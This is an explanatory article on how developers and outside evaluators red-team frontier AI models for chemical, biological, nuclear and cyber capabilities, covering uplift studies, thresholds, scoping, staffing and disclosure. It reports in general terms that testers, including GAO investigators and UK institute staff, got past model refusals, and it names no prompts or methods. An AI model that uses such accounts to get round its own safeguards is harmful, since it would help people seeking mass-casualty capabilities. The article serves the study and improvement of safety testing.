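# Red-teaming frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: scope, staffing and disclosure

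## What a dangerous-capability red-team exercise is

A dangerous-capability red-team exercise is a structured test in which people, sometimes aided by software, probe an AI model as an adversary would, looking for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. A dangerous capability is one that could materially help someone cause mass harm. The exercises concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on cyberattacks. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually run them before releasing a frontier model, one that is among the most capable yet built, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections.

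The term comes from computer security, where a red team imitates a real attacker to find the holes in a system first. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes AI red teaming as a structured process for probing systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Usage remains loose. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card* that it used the term informally and was looking for clearer words, partly to avoid false assurances. (A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.) A threat model guides the exercise by setting out who might cause which harm, by what broad path, and where an AI model could help.

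### Benchmarks, uplift studies and audits

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of 322 questions on practical laboratory know-how, written by PhD virologists. An evaluator who runs it can learn whether this year's model knows more virology than last year's. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison across models, but they don't let the evaluator follow up an interesting answer.

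A red team investigates questions such as whether a determined person could get the model to help with an important step in an attack, and it can follow up on the model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this adaptability a key advantage over benchmarks. It also warns that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, because teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws. The team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools attached to the model can all change the outcome.

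Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already have. An alarming transcript is not enough to establish uplift, because the same person might have done as well with a search engine. Uplift studies measure it with a controlled comparison, often randomised. In a study by the American research institute RAND (2024), teams of researchers played hostile non-state groups planning a biological attack. The organisers randomly gave some teams a language model and the internet, and others the internet alone. Experts then scored the plans to see whether the teams with the model had planned better.

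According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), most red-team reports lack such a baseline, and exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. Uplift studies, however, are slow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities that compared novices with and without access to models. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were released in spring 2025 and had been superseded by the time of the study.

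Some developers use both controlled studies and expert red-teaming. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reports a small controlled study in which the company's newest model gave novices some uplift. Even the best plan written with the model's help, though, contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The experts who red-teamed the model reached mixed conclusions.

An audit checks a developer or a product against a claim or a standard, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised or whether its advertised protections work. An auditor may well use red-teaming to do this, so the two labels overlap. Red-teaming also overlaps with controlled studies. A Frontier Model Forum brief on biological evaluations classifies RAND's experiment as both.

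### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests or answers), monitoring and account checks that limit misuse of a deployed model. They complicate capability testing, because when a model refuses a request, the tester learns very little about what it can do. So developers often test capability on a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests. They then test the safeguards on the version they plan to release.

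What a model can do matters even if it refuses, because refusals can fail. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, then got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for ranking the platforms. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the attack plans. The test is therefore good evidence that a patient user could get past the safeguards at the time, but weak evidence about uplift.

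Removing a model's safeguards can make it look less capable than it is if too much of its later training goes with them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model without the later stages of training tends to be less helpful and does not show the full extent of its capabilities. For GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated its analysis on an early version with minimal safeguards and on the launch version, and left aside the base model because the outside experts found it hard to use. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and without enough of it, a low result is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

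Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes the company's first large biology project, in which it gave experts an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public product. The experts still had to learn to "jailbreak" the model, that is, to get it to answer questions it was trained to refuse. Their estimate of the model's ability must have depended partly on how good they became at jailbreaking it.

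Microsoft's work on GPT-4 shows why a developer needs both kinds of test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 of the company's specialists first explored the model without Microsoft's mitigations. More than 50 then ran weekly rounds of tests on the Bing chatbot, which was built on GPT-4 and had safeguards in place. They began the later rounds with a list of known risks and still found new ones.

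### A test that can produce what it looks for

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines its subject as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a forum post that collects his definitions, includes data hazards, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence; idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details; and attention hazards, where drawing notice to a dangerous idea adds risk even if the idea is already known.

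Red-teaming can create data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. A transcript with a correct technical answer is a data hazard, and a note that some approach looked promising is an idea hazard. A press release that names the weapons topic that most worried the testers may be an attention hazard, even though it contains nothing new.

The central difficulty is that a thorough test can produce the harmful output it checks for. A chemical engineer among the GPT-4 testers told the Financial Times (2023) that his session had produced an idea for a new chemical weapon. Ahmad and colleagues list information hazards among the risks of red-teaming, because exposing a technique for getting harmful output can speed up misuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive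 to share.

Caution can also leave a test inconclusive. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, not just getting one harmful-sounding answer. Testers who want to know whether a model can supply all the pieces are therefore pushed towards assembling them. Stopping at the first worrying answer is safer, but it produces the kind of inconclusive finding that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using a proxy task, a harmless task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one, but someone must then argue that the result also applies to the dangerous task.

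Publishing the results also risks revealing dangerous information. GAO withheld its prompts and methods. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* prints a sample answer from a research-only model with parts covered by grey bars. The law can restrict even private sharing. Under US export rules, giving controlled information to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

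### Who does the work

Developers' own staff do much of the testing. External evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer, also test the model. An external evaluator can also supply an attestation, a statement by an independent party confirming that it has seen withheld material and reporting what it concluded.

The two government institutes that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart. The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that its core work, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, stayed largely the same under the new name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* shows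 that by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Developers use contractors where they lack specialists. Amazon used Nemesys Insights to test its Nova models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that the firm's staff began with human red-teaming on radiological and nuclear materials, then moved on to scored prompts and uplift studies.

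| Who | Examples | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Red teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft | Start early, see unreleased versions, work where legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away, and fix what they find | Offer independence; they also often need outside weapons expertise |
| Government institutes | UK AISI; CAISI, now CAISSI | Bring in national-security experts and compare models from rival developers; the US agreements also allow testing in classified settings | Compel access under voluntary agreements, or stand wholly apart from politics |
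| Non-profit evaluators | Alignment Research Center, SecureBio, RAND | Give a view from outside both company and government, and design benchmarks and uplift studies for others to use | See more of an unreleased model than its developer allows |
| Contractors | Nemesys Insights | Supply scarce specialists and carry experience from one developer to the next | Claim full independence from the client that chose them |

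People disagree about how far outside testers can replace government reviewers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says private testing bodies lack the capacity and security clearances to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the American institute in November 2026 as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The same Associated Press investigation, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), found that a White House office had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally, which raised concern about the institute's independence.

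### Origins in 2023

The practice took its present form around the time of GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and had recruited more than 50 by the time it published the model's system card in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, as well as law, education and economics. OpenAI acknowledged that its selection favoured people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, separately tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported that it probably could not yet do so.

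Much of this testing was light by later standards. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher on the team, said in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) that she had spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly on what she called the "non-safety" version, trying to find out whether it was much more dangerous than Google. That is an uplift question, but nobody had set up a rigorous comparison to answer it. Kahn thought the exercise was worthwhile and mainly exploratory. The published system card contained few specific examples on weapons. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI explained that the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors.

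On 21 July 2023, several AI companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House, which set them out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming of major new models, with particular attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks. They also agreed to publish their safety evaluations, though in areas such as dangerous capabilities only as far as they responsibly can.

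Anthropic published its biology work five days later. Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, far more than Kahn's 10 hours, though spread over several people. The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most areas they studied. Anthropic judged that the model's effect on a would-be attacker was probably small but growing, and thought serious risk was possible within two to three years. It withheld the details because it considered them highly sensitive, and called for impartial third parties that could handle such material.

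### What makes developers test now

The most direct reason for these exercises now comes from developers' own safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, levels of ability that a company has said in advance will trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, and the company must test a model to know whether it has reached one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose CBRN threshold depends on uplift beyond published research and tools such as internet search. That framework relies on a network of red-teamers for early warning, but the review scored the developer at 11 per cent on risk modelling, largely because the framework did not trace, step by step, how uplift would lead to harm.

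Agreements with governments are another reason. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five leading American developers now take part. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft had reached a similar agreement with the UK institute.

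President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 built on this with a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out treating the framework as mandatory licensing. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the tests involve. Later that month, Trump and several technology executives signed an accord, which is also voluntary. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), it names cyber, biological and chemical threats and asks companies to commission external assessments and send the reports to independent board committees.

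Binding law is more recent and less complete. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute on frontier models impose legal duties related to testing or disclosure. In Congress, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

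## Setting the scope of an exercise

Testers usually have days or weeks with a new model, and people could misuse it in far more ways than anyone can check in that time. The organisers of a red-team exercise therefore have to choose what to test. Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign, their word for an exercise with a defined scope, into four steps. First, the organisers write down the threat models testers should consider and their own open questions about the model, then choose testers to suit their goals. Second, they decide which versions of the model the testers will use. Third, they provide an interface, instructions and a format for recording findings. Fourth, after the testing, they sort the results and turn some of them into evaluations they can run again.

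Most of the scoping happens before organisers choose testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area of testing with a question or hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. At OpenAI, internal teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen early results and know how the company developed the model. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list.

Anthropic's 2023 method brings the outsiders in earlier. In its biology project, Anthropic first defined the threat model with specialists who had decades of experience. They worked out what information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to matter. Anthropic then expects subject experts and language-model specialists to spend 100 hours or more with the model, following a written research plan.

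There is a good case for Anthropic's order in the weapons domains. A company's own staff can see where a model has improved, but a virologist is more likely to know where an amateur would fail, and therefore which improvements would help an attacker. OpenAI's order makes more sense when a model can do something new, such as speak, and nobody outside the company has used it yet.

### Harm, actor, stage and comparison

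Developers tend to test for biological risks first. Anthropic says it made biological weapons a major initial focus because of the potential consequences, and notes that every frontier developer's safety framework mentions biological risk. It concedes that a sceptic might find this focus odd, since large language models are generalists and pose many other security threats. Priorities also depend on the product. OpenAI put natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour first for GPT-4, but misinformation and bias first for its image generator, DALL-E 3.

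"Biological weapons" is still too broad to test, because the result depends on who is using the model. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique might greatly help a novice but be of no use to a working biologist, who might gain more from help designing an experiment that the novice could not carry out. A well-resourced group may already have the skills and equipment and lack only a rare kind of specialist. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), developers fully agree only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors, though several also have thresholds for experts. Trained individuals are a realistic concern. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

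Planners also have to choose which stage of an attack to test. The Forum lists several stages at which an attacker may get stuck, including finding a workable idea, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon and releasing it. A model that helps at one stage may make little difference if the attacker would still fail at the next. The Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or the necessary materials.

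The stage largely determines the method. The Forum considers expert red-teaming well suited to testing whether a model can generate or assess ideas, and prefers uplift studies for testing whether a model helps non-experts fix problems in a procedure. Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks are better for testing what a model knows or how much research it can do by itself. An organiser who has already hired experts may be tempted to use them for every stage, including those where the developer would learn more from a controlled study with novices.

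Finally, the planners choose a baseline for judging uplift, and developers use different ones. The Forum collected its members' biological thresholds as of May 2025.

| Developer | Whose ability the model would increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources as of 2023 |
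| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | No baseline in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline year can determine the result. Testers who compare each new model with whatever is freely available that month, including last year's AI models, may find only a small gain each time, even if novices can now do far more than they could before any of the models existed. The Forum gives this as a reason to fix the year, but adds that a fixed baseline may become too rigid as circumstances change. A current baseline is better for estimating how much danger one more release would add, and a fixed one is better for estimating how much the danger has grown overall. Developers that report only comparisons with a current baseline could approve many small increases in danger without noticing that the total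 increase is large.

### Thresholds and the release decision

An exercise can inform a release decision only if someone knows what they would do about the result. Capability thresholds settle part of this in advance. The Frontier Model Forum compares them with limits on training compute, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and with limits on the likelihood or severity of harm, which capture risk directly but are hard to estimate. Most developers use capability thresholds for biology as a compromise. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) argues that planning evaluations and committing to thresholds in advance lets the company develop models faster, because it can be confident that it is doing so responsibly.

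Anthropic now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. CB-1 concerns helping people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it by replacing rare expert talent. The two levels therefore call for different actors, tasks and testers.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. The model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that earlier model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

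However, the level alone does not determine the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, put that model at the same level with lighter protections. Anthropic later gave the same lighter protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it also treats as CB-1. Finding that a model has reached CB-1 therefore narrows the company's options but leaves more than one. The company can also release one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos, which is less restricted.

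Mythos 5.2, released in November, also fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the system card on an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This is a serious weakness, because if nobody has named a figure in advance, a company can treat each rise as one more modest improvement.

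Developers can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among its policy changes. In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that the threat model had covered significant help to attackers in general and now covered only models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. He called this a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder for a model to reach, and noted that Anthropic's policy described the change as a revision while the system card called it a clarification. The narrower wording gives testers something more definite to test, but it leaves out models that help in other ways, such as by saving an already competent team months of work.

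OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

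Two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, also reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level, in cybersecurity, and High in biology and chemistry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and accepted that this made both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Despite the Critical rating, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

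Thresholds of this kind affect the design of the tests as well as the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology evaluations for High and Critical. This helps readers see which result bears on which level, though someone still has to interpret words such as "meaningful" and "significant". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve developers it reviewed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that their thresholds often rely on subjective language.

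### Open-ended tests, structured tests and benchmarks

Once the planners have a question, they must decide how closely testers should stick to it. For exploratory work, Ahmad and colleagues often give testers open-ended instructions to test the model as they like. For more structured work, they may set the domains, threat models and reporting format beforehand.

Open-ended testing can find problems the organisers did not think to ask about. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. Testers with a fixed list of weapons questions would probably have missed this. Yet most of the twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

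Structured tests make it easier to relate a result to a threshold, but they can go out of date quickly. The UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI stressed that the results showed only a minimum level of ability. A test that a model passes every time cannot measure how much more the model can do.

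A narrow scope is sometimes sensible when access is short. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It concentrated on whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it had not tried to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's system card describes external testing as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, but that agreement is not an independent check of the threshold.

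Expert time is expensive, so developers have to decide when to use it. In *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, Barrett and colleagues (2024) compare open benchmarks with closed red-teaming by experts. The benchmarks are cheaper but less accurate, because they have to omit sensitive details that closed red-teaming can include. They propose running a range of models through both and checking whether the scores correlate. If they do, a developer could run the benchmarks often during development and call in experts when a model scores highly.

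Screening models with a benchmark saves expert time only if its scores correlate with red-team results, which Barrett and colleagues expected but had not yet shown. A developer could also weaken the correlation by training a model on the benchmark's questions. A misleadingly low score is the more serious error, because it could keep experts from examining a dangerous model, while a misleadingly high one wastes some of their time.

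Anthropic's 2023 method uses experts from the start and then turns their knowledge into automated evaluations. This takes more resources at first, and by the end of the biology project Anthropic had more experiments it wanted to run than when it began. But the resulting benchmark reflects what specialists found worrying, including material too sensitive to publish. The two approaches can also be used in sequence, with experts who test one generation of models writing the benchmarks that screen the next. Ahmad and colleagues similarly say that the choice between manual testing and benchmarks depends on how mature the existing evaluations are and how far people trust them.

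For novel weapons, those evaluations are not yet mature. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* pointed out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Benchmark-first screening is also much less useful once a developer's main models all score highly, because the developer then calls in the experts every time. It still makes sense for smaller models, for frequent checks during training, and for choosing which weaknesses or strengths the experts should examine first.

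### Signs of a badly drawn scope

One sign of a bad scope is that no result could change the decision to release the model. The report may arrive after the launch date, or the company may never have said what it would do about a bad result. A planner can check for this before the exercise starts by writing down the worst plausible finding, who would act on it and what they would do. If nobody can say who would act or what they would do, the exercise may still produce useful research, but it isn't evidence for releasing the model.

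SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an exercise that led to a change before release. The biosecurity non-profit received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It had found that an early variant, tested with its system-level classifiers off, rarely refused a set of requests designed to test its safeguards. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If the finding had appeared only in the final report, OpenAI would have had four days to respond before release.

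Some tests are worth running even though no decision depends on their results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test that measures whether a model can predict the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Such tests may help researchers design later ones, but counting them as evidence that a model is safe to release would be a mistake if no score would have stopped the release.

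Another sign is a domain that appears in the developer's threat models but not in its tests, because the organisers could not find anyone to do the work. Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate, since few outsiders have both the relevant knowledge and permission to use it. Anthropic left this testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluated Claude in a classified environment. A developer without such a partner should record the domain as untested, because if it writes only that the exercise raised no nuclear concerns, readers may think the model was tested for them.

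Organisers sometimes build the scope around the people they already know. A team with several virologists and no chemist will tend to produce biology findings, regardless of what the model can do in chemistry. Organisers who write the threat model before approaching testers can see this gap while there may still be time to fill it.

### An invented exercise

The following exercise is invented. A developer is six weeks from releasing a new model. The model scored high enough on biology benchmarks during training that the developer has engaged twelve experts for 40 hours each. The total of 480 hours is about three times the number of hours in Anthropic's 2023 biology project. The experts will test a helpful-only model and a release candidate, which is the version with safeguards that the developer intends to launch.

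After discussing the threat model with the experts, the developer decides to test only whether the model could help someone with a biology degree but no specialist experience plan the laboratory work behind a known biological threat substantially better than they could with a search engine and published papers. The exercise excludes novel weapons, acquiring materials, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the written plan lists them as untested.

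The twelve experts can judge whether the model's answers are correct, whether the person in the question could act on them, and whether a search would have provided the same help. They can't measure uplift directly, because none of them is that person. An uplift study would give a better estimate, but six weeks is a short time to recruit participants and run one.

Before they see the model, the experts also agree on what "substantially" means. They list the main steps in the planning and count help as substantial if it is correct and usable for most of those steps in at least half of their attempts. These thresholds are a judgement, and other experts might have chosen differently. The developer then commits to the following responses.

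| What the experts find | What the developer will do |
|---|---|
| The helpful-only model adds little to a search engine | Release on schedule with standard safeguards |
| The helpful-only model gives substantial help, but the experts cannot get it from the release candidate | Release with additional biological classifiers and monitoring |
| The experts can get substantial help from the release candidate as well | Postpone the release, repair the safeguards and test them again |
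| The experts disagree about the helpful-only model, or run out of time | Assume that it gives substantial help and decide on that basis |

Each expert will work one eight-hour day a week for five weeks, which leaves the sixth week for the decision. The experts will spend four of their five days on the agreed question, for a total of 384 hours of structured work. On the remaining day they can explore the model's biology abilities as they like, which adds 96 hours of open-ended testing.

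## Choosing and looking after the testers

Ahmad and colleagues suggest recruiting testers from among individuals with subject knowledge or experience of attacking systems, academic groups, and companies that sell red-teaming. The best mix varies with the model, and they list professional background, education, age, gender, location and languages as things to consider. In a weapons exercise, technical knowledge matters most, but the exercise needs several kinds, and few people have more than one.

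### The skills a team needs

Domain scientists, such as virologists and chemists, can tell whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer from a language model often reads as smoothly as a right one, so a tester without scientific training can mistake a plausible error for a dangerous capability. Scientists also know which problems slow down real laboratory work, so they know which questions are worth asking. OpenAI used scientists in this way to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments.

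People who know past weapons programmes can advise on problems a laboratory scientist may never have had to think about, such as how a group would acquire controlled materials, hide its work or cope with unskilled members. For the radiological and nuclear tests of Amazon's first Nova models, the contractor Nemesys Insights used eight experts with "operational and technological knowledge". They worked in two teams on two scenarios, building and refining threat plans over six hours.

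Model specialists know how to get good work out of a language model and how to get past its refusals. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AI experts at the UK AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

A model specialist working alone may get past the refusal but be unable to tell whether the answer is any good, and is therefore likely to report dangers that aren't there. Scientists on their own are likely to miss some real dangers, because they may give up at the refusal or blame the model for a mediocre answer that their own poor prompting produced. It helps to have the two work side by side, because the scientist can see what is missing from a half-right answer and the specialist can work out how to ask for it.

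The team also needs graders who did not write the questions. Someone who wrote a question knows what a good answer would contain and can fill in a missing step without noticing. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology test in which three subject experts scored each of the model's answers blind. They rated its direct answers 8.7 out of 10 on average for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. A grader without the relevant training would have struggled to see what the answers left out.

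Large technology companies can staff cyber tests from within more easily than biological tests. Amazon's own security teams carried out the hands-on cyber tests of Nova Premier, while Nemesys handled the biological ones. Cyber tests are often easier to grade too, because an attack on a test system usually either works or fails, whereas a plan for laboratory work can look convincing and still fail at a step that only a specialist would question.

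### What developers disclose about their testers

To judge how much weight to give an exercise, a reader needs at least the number of testers, their hours and their qualifications. Published accounts rarely give all of these. Amazon's are among the more useful because they name the contractors and describe what each one did. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent of the Amazon exercises below. The Anthropic entry comes from *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute campaign group's comparison of AI companies. The GPT-4 entry is an early point of comparison.

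| Exercise | Testers | Time | Qualifications | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, all domains (2023) | More than 50 | About 10 hours for one tester, by her own account | Chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity and other fields | Alignment Research Center |
| Amazon, first Nova models, radiological and nuclear | 8 | A six-hour planning cycle | Operational and technological knowledge | Nemesys Insights |
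| Amazon, first Nova models, biology and chemistry | Not given | Not given | Described for the organisations, not the individuals | Deloitte for biology, the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University for chemistry |
| Amazon, Nova Premier, biology (2025) | Three per answer, total not given | Not given | "Subject-matter experts" | Nemesys Insights |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite, CBRN (2026) | Nearly 800 | Not given | Not given | Nemesys Insights |
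| Anthropic, biological uplift trial (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to two days | Not given in the institute's summary | SepalAI and Mercor for participants, Deloitte for grading |

The Nova 2.0 Lite study had about a hundred times as many participants as the first Nova radiological and nuclear exercise, but its results are harder to interpret from the published account. Nemesys found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack planning, and Amazon added more filters and monitoring in response. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues don't say whether the participants were novices or specialists, or how long they worked, so readers can't tell which threat model the finding supports.

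Anthropic's trial was much smaller, with no more than ten people in a group, so one unusually good or bad participant could noticeably change the average. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Both groups drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic kept the graders separate from the participants, which is one of the cheaper ways to make a result more trustworthy.

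As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. These companies may still have used human testers in ways other than uplift trials. One of Anthropic's system cards, for example, has separate headings for uplift trials, expert red-teaming and red-teaming with the American government institute. A head count from one of these exercises doesn't give the total number of people who tested the model.

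Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose testers' backgrounds and areas of focus. Reporting the number of testers and hours spent on each domain would add little work and reveal almost nothing that could help an attacker.

### Vetting and confidentiality

An organiser has to establish that a tester can do the work and can be trusted with the results. Publications, laboratory experience and references help show competence. Trust is harder to check. Organisers usually confirm the tester's identity, employer and sources of funding, and ask people who have worked with them. For some material, nationality and security clearance also matter.

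Strict vetting favours people the organiser already knows, because they are the easiest to vet. A developer that recruits only through personal contacts will tend to get testers with similar training, who may overlook the same things. A developer can instead invite applications and vet the people who apply, as OpenAI has done for part of its safeguard testing. Hindustan Times reports that the company offers a $50,000 bounty to vetted applicants who try to break its biology safeguards. This brings in people the company would not have thought to ask, but it also means vetting more strangers.

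Confidentiality agreements cover several kinds of information, which need different periods of protection. A dangerous answer from the model may need to stay secret indefinitely. Details of an unreleased product usually stop being sensitive at launch. A tester's overall conclusion often needs no protection, and keeping it secret may serve only the developer. An agreement that puts all of these under one clause could stop a tester from warning anyone about a serious problem that the developer has decided to ignore.

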